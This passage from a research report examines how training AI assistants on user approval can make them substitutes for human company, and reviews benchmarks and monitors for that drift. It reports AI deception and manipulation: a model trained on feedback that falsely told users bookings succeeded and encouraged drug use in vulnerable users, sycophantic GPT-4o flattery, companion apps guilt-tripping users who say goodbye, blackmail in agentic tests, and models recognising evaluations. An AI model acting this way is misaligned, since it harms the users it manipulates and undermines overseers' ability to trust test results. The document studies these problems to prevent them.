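The engagement advantage shrank because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging with each session and came to find the formal ones more engaging. Moderate relationship-seeking was more appealing than the most intense kind throughout.

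Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which the researchers call *separation distress*, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions of the AI, and faster with relationship-seeking versions. Over the same period, people felt less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting and liking diverging, a pattern that researchers also see in addiction.

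About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern is an early warning sign of dependence, but it doesn't establish that a person is dependent.

#### Limits of the measures

The researchers measured separation distress with a single question about feeling sad that "my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Some may have been reacting to the end of the study, in which case the increase would not reliably predict what happens when use continues.

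The team also let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had only one session, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions showed no clear overall difference in goodbyes.

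The trial measured emotional and social health with questionnaires on mood, anxiety, loneliness and social connection. The estimates are precise enough to rule out large average effects over a month, but not harm to a small group or effects that take years. Because the trial set how long people talked, it can't show whether a relationship-seeking assistant would have kept them chatting on evenings they might have spent with friends.

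#### Why a first session misleads

The engagement advantage fell from 11 points to 4, so first-session ratings overstate how much people will enjoy this behaviour once they are used to it.

Amplification makes the error larger. Suppose the first-session advantage corresponds to the 60% win rate in the earlier example, and the reward gap shrinks in proportion to the ratings. By the twentieth session, the gap would be 0.15 and the win rate 54%. At a training strength of 5, a model trained on the first-session ratings would choose the relationship-seeking reply 88% of the time, compared with 68% for a model trained on the twentieth-session ratings. The correspondence between ratings and win rates is invented, but the example shows how a model trained on early ratings can keep favoring relationship-seeking replies after users' preference for them has weakened.

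Training on later ratings would weaken the push toward relationship-seeking but not remove it, because people still found the relationship-seeking versions somewhat more engaging after four weeks.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

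OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

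OpenAI's checks mostly supported the release. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Afterwards, it promised to consider blocking releases over problems with a model's personality.

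This episode shows that training on short-term approval can change a widely used product within days. It is weaker evidence about substitution, because OpenAI did not report whether users saw less of other people, and the update did not last long enough to show much about that.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Training on users' approval can also teach a model to treat people differently depending on how easily it can win them over. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a small Llama model and simulated users. The model talked to users about personal problems, helped them book tickets, advised them on risky choices and discussed politics. The researchers repeatedly trained it on the conversations that users rated especially well or badly.

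When bookings failed, the model learned to tell users that the bookings had succeeded. In the therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it for doing so. It learned this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and it behaved properly with the rest.

The simulated vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and their background information gave the model clues to this. Real users may give similar clues when they write that they have nobody else to talk to. A model could therefore discourage only the loneliest users from seeing friends, since they might give it high ratings for telling them that the chatbot is enough. Average results would hide this behaviour because the model would still suggest seeing friends to most people.

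The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training and using other models to filter out harmful conversations. Both had limited success, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training can produce, but not how often it happens in real products.

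*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines misalignment in models that compete for audiences. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) presents a method that uses simulated engagement as a training signal. Its ethics statement acknowledges that developers could use simulated rewards to encourage addictive behaviour, and names long-term satisfaction and constructive engagement as the goals instead.

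### Apps that resist goodbyes

If a company rewards engagement, an assistant can get more reward by keeping a user talking after they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The team then classified the replies.

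| App | Farewells that met with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37% across the five apps other than Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were to express hurt, hint at something the user would miss out on, or describe physically holding the user back.

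The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, the averages were 98 seconds and 3.6 messages.

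The hint that there was more to hear made people curious, and the pushier replies made some angry enough to argue. They stayed for these reasons, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. If a training system measured success by the number of messages, these conversations would have counted as successes.

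The audit doesn't show that training caused the apps' behaviour. Companies may have written instructions that encourage it, users create many of the characters on some of these apps, and models may copy clingy dialogue from fiction. The result for Flourish suggests that companions needn't behave this way. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid these tactics, since another of the experiments found that they made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others.

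### Rewarding what happens later

One remedy is to reward assistants for how things turn out for users. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to turn it on and could pick the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any pushback, which the user could overrule.

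Training such a mode is difficult because the results arrive late. If someone regrets in January how they spent November, it is hard to tell which of several hundred replies contributed. Anderson and colleagues describe three possible training signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Developers could score individual replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering support without endorsing everything the user believes.
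- They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards.
- They could ask users later about regret or progress, and favour the kinds of conversation that led to better answers.

Follow-up questions could be intrusive, and many people won't answer them. Anderson and colleagues accept this and propose asking permission and collecting as little information as possible. They also acknowledge that even an optional mode can be paternalistic, for example if its name or default settings steer people.

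An optional mode suits users who want to change a habit and leaves contented users alone. But a general well-being score could still miss what a particular user wants. A better follow-up question for the November user would be whether they have seen their friends as much as they hoped. People may welcome this approach, since participants in the PRISM-X survey rated methods based on their explicit judgements and stated preferences at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer what they want. Anderson and colleagues propose a direction for research and have not yet shown that a model trained this way improves anyone's life.

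### Penalising a kind of reply

Developers could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply does something unwanted. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. The corrected reward is r − λA, where r is the original reward, A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user's mistake and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

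The same calculation works for the November example. If A marks replies that offer company without mentioning friends, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the reward gap. The model then gives each reply half the time, as it did before training, no matter how strongly training optimizes for reward. Developers could apply the penalty only when a user has expressed a wish for more human company, so it wouldn't affect users who are happy chatting with the assistant.

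The unwanted replies are hard to detect reliably. A model might learn to make its own company sound much more appealing than friends, yet still pass the detector by including a token sentence about them.

### Limiting changes to what people want

A penalty on replies doesn't directly address what happens to the user's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose rules for how far an AI may change them. One rule, *bounded influence*, compares a user's expected preferences under the AI with those expected under some baseline, such as a more neutral assistant. At each time t, the difference is

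Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t with the AI], E[θ_t with the baseline]),

where θ_t stands for the user's preferences at time t, E for an expected value and d for a measure of distance. The rule caps both the difference at any one time and the total over the whole period.

Suppose a man rates his wish to see friends at 8 out of 10 and then starts using an AI companion that tells him every night that friends always disappoint people. Over the next four months, his rating falls to 7, 6, 5 and then 4. If his rating would have stayed at 8 with a neutral assistant, the monthly differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. A cap of 6 on the total would rule out this companion.

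No one can observe what the same man would have wanted with a different assistant. A company could estimate average effects by randomly assigning users to different versions, but it could miss harm that way. If half the users came to want more company and the other half less, the average might not change. The rule also counts welcome changes, such as a shy person gaining enough confidence to want friends. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence people and that some influence is good, so developers would still have to decide which changes to allow.

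### When the habit produces the approval

Kanwal and Tran also propose a *reflective-endorsement* constraint. It requires

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where τ is everything that happened over the period, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, D is how dissatisfied they are when they look back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows. This rule would catch many harmful habits. If the November user looked back in spring and wished they had spent those evenings with friends, D would be high.

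However, the companion that talked the man out of wanting friends would satisfy this constraint. After four months of chatting, he no longer wants to see his friends much, so he doesn't regret those months. The companion has changed the preferences he uses to judge it. A system trained only to satisfy this constraint could learn to change people's standards because that is easier than meeting them.

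Judging the period by his original preferences would catch the problem, but it would also block good changes. Someone who dreaded solitude and has learned to love it shouldn't be held to their earlier preference. Kanwal and Tran discuss a stricter test, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, which allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Very few useful actions would pass, so an assistant following the test would often do nothing.

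Combining rules works better. The man's companion could violate the limit on influence, and it could also violate another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, which forbids an AI from making a person's factual beliefs less accurate. If the companion had falsely told him that his friends didn't care, it would have broken that second rule however happy he was. A developer could also ask him to reconsider after a voluntary break from the companion, though this could be hard on someone with little other company.

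Later regret is therefore good evidence that something went wrong, while later approval is weaker evidence that nothing did.

### Does character training carry over?

Developers can also try to give a model values that lead it to treat users well in situations nobody planned for. In May 2026, Anthropic reported experiments on when such training carries over to new situations. The company was trying to reduce *agentic misalignment*, in which an AI acting on its own does something harmful, such as blackmailing someone in a fictional test.

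Training Claude on situations similar to a test improved its behavior on that test, but not on audits that used other situations. Anthropic considers this risky because the test becomes less able to detect a problem that remains.

Other training carried over better, though it did not resemble the tests. Anthropic trained Claude to advise people facing difficult ethical choices. It also trained Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, which together cut misaligned behaviour by more than two-thirds. Anthropic concluded that examples of good behaviour are often not enough, and that its best methods taught Claude to explain why some actions are better than others.

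These results suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on a few scripted conversations about loneliness. A model trained on them might learn to mention friends whenever a user writes "I'm lonely", but fail to notice when someone who said they wanted to get outside asks for a tenth virtual walk in a row. Teaching the model why people's own wishes matter might help in both cases. But Anthropic's experiments tested harmful actions such as blackmail, so developers would still need to test whether the same training makes a model less likely to drift toward substitutes.

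## How can tests detect drift toward substitution?

To detect drift toward substitution, researchers have to compare an assistant's replies at two points, such as the beginning and end of a conversation, or before and after an update. Most existing tests instead measure how often a model behaves in ways that could encourage people to rely on it. Repeating such a test can reveal drift, but only in the behaviour the test covers.

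### EUDAIMONIA

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested 26 language models from six companies against rules they call the Social AI Design Code. They developed the code with psychologists, trust-and-safety staff at AI companies, and attorneys in lawsuits over harm to young users. It has three principles:

- A chatbot should be open and consistent about not being human.
- It should protect relationships between people, so it should not fake intimacy or present itself as a replacement for them.
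- It should not prolong conversations beyond what the user asked for.

The test covers nine rules that a judge can apply to a single reply, such as rules against flattery and against claiming to have feelings. The rule closest to substitution forbids *human relationship replacement*, in which the model offers itself as a substitute for human connection when a user is distressed or having trouble with other people.

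The researchers built and ran the test in four steps:

1. They searched WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to share them, and kept 322 opening messages that had led ChatGPT to break a rule.
2. They had AI models rewrite other WildChat messages to make violations more likely, and kept 647 that still sounded natural. When seven people tried to pick the real message out of a pair, they were right only 29% of the time.
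3. Three older models answered all 969 messages. The researchers added a check for every rule that any of these models broke, which brought the total to 3,147 checks.
4. Each of the 26 models answered every message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies.

Across all 26 models, the *violation rate*, or share of checks failed, was 63% for the rule against replacing human relationships, tied for the highest of the nine rules. The researchers chose messages that had already led at least one model to break the rule, so 63% is not the share of lonely users who receive such a reply. Only about 150 of the 3,147 checks concern this rule.

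Overall violation rates ranged from 13.8% for xAI's Grok 4.7 to 67.3% for Grok 3, which xAI had released 19 months earlier. Developers can apparently reduce this behaviour greatly, but it doesn't disappear as models become more capable. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score higher than Grok 4.7 on a general index of ability, yet they broke the rules more often.

Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before replying, did not help either. Claude Opus 4.6 had a violation rate of 30.8% without it and 30.9% to 31.6% with three different amounts of it. The researchers tested only one model, but the result suggests that models break these rules because of what they have learned to treat as a good reply, not because they lack time to think.

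A developer could also lower a model's violation rate by training it on the test. The researchers published the opening messages in May 2026 but kept a set of longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the lowest violation rates on both sets, so their results don't seem to come only from training on the published messages.

#### Longer conversations

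The private set contains 229 real conversations of two to five turns, with 728 checks. Here, a model fails a check if any of its replies in the conversation breaks the rule.

| Model | Checks failed, opening messages | Checks failed, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
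| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

Of the 15 models that took both tests, 13 had higher violation rates in the longer conversations. This isn't good evidence that models get worse as a conversation goes on. A model that writes several replies has more chances to fail each check, and the researchers selected conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. The earlier replies also came from ChatGPT, so the test can't measure how a model's own earlier replies affect its later ones. Only 23 of the 728 checks concern replacing human relationships.

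A smaller experiment by the same team gives better evidence of drift. They took 90 of the opening messages and had another AI play the user for three more exchanges with each of three models. When a model's first reply followed a rule, its second reply broke that rule 25.6% of the time and its fourth reply 31.5% of the time. When the first reply broke the rule, later replies broke it about 68% of the time, with no upward trend. The drift over four turns was therefore modest, though these figures combine all nine rules.

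#### Does the test count ordinary warmth as harm?

Some of the rules are so broad that a friendly shopkeeper would often break them without harming anyone. The rule against prolonging conversations covers "Come back anytime", "I'm always here for you" and any warmth beyond the request, such as an affectionate sign-off after a factual answer. Another rule covers "gonna" and "Oh!".

Huang and colleagues reply that each rule is a default, which an informed adult can override by asking for role-play or a companion. They also say that a violation is behaviour that earlier research links to risk, and don't claim that a single reply harms anyone. This argument is reasonable when an assistant claims to have human feelings, since relationship-seeking behaviour increased separation distress in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, but it is less convincing for a casual interjection such as "Oh!"

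The rule on relationships raises a harder problem. Under one version of the judge's instructions, which the researchers used to select messages, a reply to a lonely user breaks the rule if it fails to encourage human connection. But under OpenAI's Model Spec, a good reply can offer a lonely user a chat and ask what would help, without mentioning friends. A strict judge could mark that reply as a violation, and could also penalise a kind reply to someone who has no friends within reach, or who is content with AI company but hasn't explicitly asked for a companion.

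Judges also apply the rules differently. Given the same replies, Claude Opus 4.6 found that 49.3% broke the rule against prolonging conversations, while GPT-5.4 found that 79.3% did. The overall ranking of models hardly changed with the judge. Paraphrasing 18 messages changed the verdict in 21.9% of comparisons.

EUDAIMONIA is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they do harm. A developer should read the failing replies before training a model to avoid them. Otherwise, the training may produce a colder assistant that is no better at respecting what users want.

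### INTIMA, HumaneBench and ImpactBench

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) measured how models respond when users treat them as companions. They identified 31 types of companionship behaviour, such as naming the AI or confiding in it about grief, largely from 53 detailed Reddit posts. Three AI models then wrote 368 messages showing these behaviours. Four other models each answered every message once, and another model judged how strongly each reply encouraged companionship or set boundaries.

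All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to direct users to other people when they expressed love or friendship for the AI, but it set few boundaries when users described grief, loneliness or other difficulties. A developer that tested only one of these situations could misjudge its model.

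*Isolation*, in which a model presents itself as better than human company, was the rarest of the companionship-encouraging behaviours. This does not necessarily conflict with the 63% that Huang and colleagues found, because INTIMA counts only explicit claims that AI is superior, whereas EUDAIMONIA also covers approving of a user's withdrawal from others or consistently taking the user's side in quarrels. EUDAIMONIA also applies its rule only to messages that had already caused trouble. A model can help displace a user's friends without claiming to be better than they are, so a test for substitution needs the broader definition.

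INTIMA rates one reply at a time, but researchers can apply its measures throughout a conversation. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) does this by having three AI judges rate the reply each time a simulated user discloses something personal. All three judges gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. Plotting these ratings turn by turn would show whether a model's replies become clingier as a user discloses more.

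HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, tests how easily someone can make a model disregard users' well-being. Rumage (2025) reports in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* that HumaneBench's developers gave 15 models 800 scenarios and judged the replies against eight principles, including respect for users' attention and support for healthy relationships. They ran the scenarios with no special instructions, with instructions to follow the principles, and with instructions to disregard them.

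All 15 models tested on HumaneBench behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. When told to disregard the benchmark's principles, more than two-thirds became actively harmful, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably. This matters for companion apps because an app's developer can write instructions that its users never see. But HumaneBench scores single replies, and one of its developers wrote in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that finding out whether a model fosters dependence requires tracking patterns over time.

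ImpactBench, described in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tests whole conversations. An AI plays a teenage or adult user with a hidden goal, and a judge decides whether a particular good or bad behaviour occurred. The researchers ran 48,540 conversations with ten models. In emotional conversations, models often encouraged healthy ways of coping, but they almost always invited the user to keep talking, avoiding this only 1.7% of the time.

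That figure is so low partly because the conversations are stress tests. Experts judged that about 71% of the conversations they sampled put the model under significant or extreme pressure. It may also be unrealistic to expect an assistant never to invite a distressed person to continue. The transcripts are more informative about drift than the figure is. For example, a test of only the first reply would have missed the change in one conversation, where a model gave balanced advice about a job offer, then told the user to turn it down after the user pressed for a definite answer.

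### OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance

OpenAI has measured a related problem, undesired replies in conversations about mental health, in both tests and real use. In October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update reduced these replies by 65–80% across several areas.

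One of these areas is *emotional reliance*. OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It reports several results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Undesired replies in real use, compared with the August 2025 version | About 80% fewer |
| Acceptable replies in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations | 97%, up from 50% |
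| Undesired replies in difficult conversations, as judged by experts | 42% fewer than GPT-4o |
| Weekly users showing possible signs of heightened attachment | About 0.15% |

These results are good evidence that the update changed how ChatGPT answers the kinds of message OpenAI had in mind, but weaker evidence about other messages. OpenAI used its detailed guides to good and bad replies both to teach the model and to measure its progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test around cases in which its existing models did badly, so the older version was bound to score low. An 80% reduction also doesn't show how many undesired replies remain, because falls from 50% to 10% and from 5% to 1% are both 80% reductions. Experts agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether replies were acceptable.

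In OpenAI's example of an improved reply, a user writes that they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people give the user, "not replace them", and that the user deserves connection with others. This reply could help someone who misses their friends, but the divorced man who is happy with his AI partner might find it patronising. A test based on this standard would reward the reply in both cases.

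OpenAI said it would make emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models. Later system cards, OpenAI's safety reports on its models, suggest that progress has slowed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking on its challenging prompts. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz saw no improvement on OpenAI's measures for mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. The October 2025 model had already scored 97.6%, which left little room for improvement. A test with scores this high is better at detecting a decline than an improvement, though OpenAI warns that scores vary somewhat from run to run. OpenAI's August 2026 card, which covers updates to GPT-5.6, added tests for users under 18 and mental health tests in which OpenAI simulates the user.

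### Monitoring conversations as they happen

A company could also look for signs of attachment while people are using its product. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) tested a way to do this in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, such as a fan's to a television presenter. After every message, their system uses a language model to check five times whether the conversation so far shows such a relationship. If enough of the checks find one, the system stops the conversation or rephrases the chatbot's reply.

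The researchers had Claude write thirty conversations. In ten, the user formed a parasocial relationship with the chatbot. In another ten, the chatbot was sycophantic but no such relationship formed, and the remaining ten had neither feature.

| Yes answers needed out of five | Parasocial conversations caught | Sycophantic conversations wrongly flagged | Other conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
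| Five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The system made no mistakes when it required all five answers to be yes, and it usually caught parasocial conversations within the first three messages. But an AI wrote these conversations to fit the categories, and real attachments are likely to be less obvious. The system also used about ten times as much computation as an ordinary chatbot.

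False alarms would be a serious problem in a product with many users. OpenAI estimates that 150 of every 100,000 users show heightened attachment. If a monitor flagged all 150 but also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1,000 other people, and 87% of its alarms would be false. A test with only 20 harmless conversations is far too small to show whether the false-alarm rate is above 1%.

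Even a correct alarm doesn't show that the user wants help, and a user who is attached to the assistant may also have a busy social life. A company could use the alarm to decide when the assistant should check whether the user has stated a preference for real experience, rather than to stop the conversation. OpenAI has methods for recognising risks that only become clear over time, but has focused them on self-harm and harm to others.

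Researchers can also study past conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used a privacy-preserving method to look for *disempowerment potential* in 1.5 million Claude conversations. This is the risk that a conversation would distort the user's view of reality, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and lifestyle.

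The researchers found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time, and that users rated conversations with this potential more highly than others. The ratings fit the concern that training on approval can reward replies that people would later regret. Someone who wants to see friends but keeps staying in to chat is also doing something close to acting against their values. But the transcripts don't show what users did after the conversation, so the study measured only the potential for harm.

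### What existing tests miss

These tests mostly apply the same standard to every user. To test whether an assistant respects a preference for real experience, researchers have to state that preference in the conversation and check whether the assistant responds differently. INTIMA's list of user behaviours includes preferring AI to people but omits wanting to see more of people. EUDAIMONIA's main test uses only an opening message, so a user can't state a wish and later ask for something that conflicts with it.

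The tests also focus on relationships. None of EUDAIMONIA's rules covers nature or virtual worlds, so an assistant could pass every check while ignoring a user's wish to spend more time outside.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the evidence that it can recognise evaluations. A simulated user who describes their loneliness in polished paragraphs could easily reveal that the conversation is a test.

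### A proposal for a paired test

The following test is a proposal, and all its figures are invented. It would measure how much a user's stated wish changes an assistant's replies, and whether that effect shrinks.

1. Researchers write scenarios about friends, real events and the outdoors. Each scenario has two versions that differ in only one early sentence. In one version, the user writes, "I want to see more of my friends this autumn." In the other, they write, "I want to repaint my kitchen this autumn."
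2. The user later asks for a simulated substitute, such as an evening's company. In half the conversations, the request comes in the second message. In the other half, it comes in the twentieth, after a long discussion of unrelated things.
3. A judge decides whether the assistant's reply offers only the substitute. A reply does not count as substitute-only if it also mentions the user's wish, asks what they would prefer or suggests a step toward the real thing.

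Each test conversation contains only one such request. A good assistant mentions a user's wish once and then drops it, so if the user asked again, its silence about the wish would look like drift.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| When the user makes the request | Substitute-only replies, wish stated | Substitute-only replies, no wish stated | Effect of the wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second message | 15% | 40% | 25 points |
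| Twentieth message | 35% | 45% | 10 points |

Early in the conversation, stating a preference for real experience reduces the share of replies that offer only a substitute by 25 percentage points. By the twentieth message, the reduction is only 10 points, so the assistant has become less responsive to what the user said they wanted.

Substitute-only replies rise from 15% to 35% among users who stated a wish for real experience, and by 5 points among users who never stated one. Without the second group for comparison, researchers couldn't tell that 5 points of the 20-point rise are unrelated to the wish. The remaining 15 points measure how much less the wish influences replies.

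The 40% and 45% are not failure rates. Those users asked for company and never said they wanted anything else, so simply providing it may be the best reply. A developer shouldn't try to reduce these figures to zero.

The test needs many conversations. With 100 in each of the four groups, the margin of error around the 15-point loss would be about 18 points, so the loss could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each group, the margin would be about 9 points.

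#### Comparing versions and memories

Developers could repeat the test, with the same scenarios and judge, whenever they update a model. If the effect of the wish at the twentieth message fell from 10 points to 3 after an update, the new version would be ignoring users' wishes more than the old one did, even if it scored better on flattery or claims of human feelings. Developers should keep some scenarios private, as Huang and colleagues did, so that a model can't learn the test.

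The researchers could also put the wish in an earlier session and give the assistant only its usual memory of that session. If the effect disappears, they should check whether the memory system stored the wish, because fixing an assistant that ignored a stored wish is different from fixing a memory system that never stored it.

Scenarios about nature would work the same way. In one, a user might mention wanting to walk in the woods more often, then ask for a virtual forest after work. In a matching scenario, the user is recovering from surgery and can't go out, so providing the forest without comment would be a good reply.

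#### Penalising needless reminders

An assistant could get a perfect score on the main test by recommending time with friends or time outdoors in every reply. The test should also include conversations in which a reminder would be unwelcome or useless. For example, the user might have withdrawn their preference for real experience, seen their friends the day before, or asked the assistant to stop making suggestions. Any reminder in these conversations would count against the assistant.

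Suppose an update reduces substitute-only replies from 35% to 10% when users have said they prefer real experience, but raises needless reminders from 5% to 50%. The model has mostly learned to give more reminders, whether or not they are needed. Researchers should report both rates, because a single combined score could hide the increase in needless reminders. The right balance also depends on how many users have this preference. If only one in ten does, an assistant that reminds everyone will annoy nine people for each one it might help.

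### Following what happens to users

Even a perfect score on the paired test wouldn't show that anyone saw more of their friends, because users may ignore good suggestions. A reply that fails may also turn out well, for example if an evening of chat gives someone the confidence to ring a friend the next day. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring harm itself would require observing users over time, and MIT Media Lab calls linking its scores to real outcomes an essential next step.

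Experiments in which people give up AI can show the effect of using an assistant at all. To compare two versions of an assistant, a developer could randomly assign consenting users to one or the other for several months. The developer would ask them at the start what they wanted, and then every month whether they had spent as much time with friends or outdoors as they had hoped. Someone who wanted quiet evenings with a chatbot and got them would count as a success.

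Developers would have good reason to trust the paired test if the version that did better on it also helped more people live as they wished. If that version didn't help more people, developers might be training their models to do little more than write the right sentence.

Such research creates privacy risks. Linking conversations to surveys would create a record of what someone confided, how lonely they were, and whom they saw that month. A leak could be very damaging, and the transcripts would contain details about friends and relatives who had never agreed to take part. Monitoring every conversation for signs of attachment would extend these risks to people who had not joined a study.

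Random assignment can avoid much of this loss of privacy. Researchers can find out which version worked better from which version each person used and how they answered the survey, without reading anyone's conversations. But they couldn't tell which replies had made the difference. They could ask a smaller group for separate permission to study some transcripts, and delete them afterwards. People who agree may be less private or less attached to their chatbot than those who refuse, so the results might not apply to the users who confide in it most.
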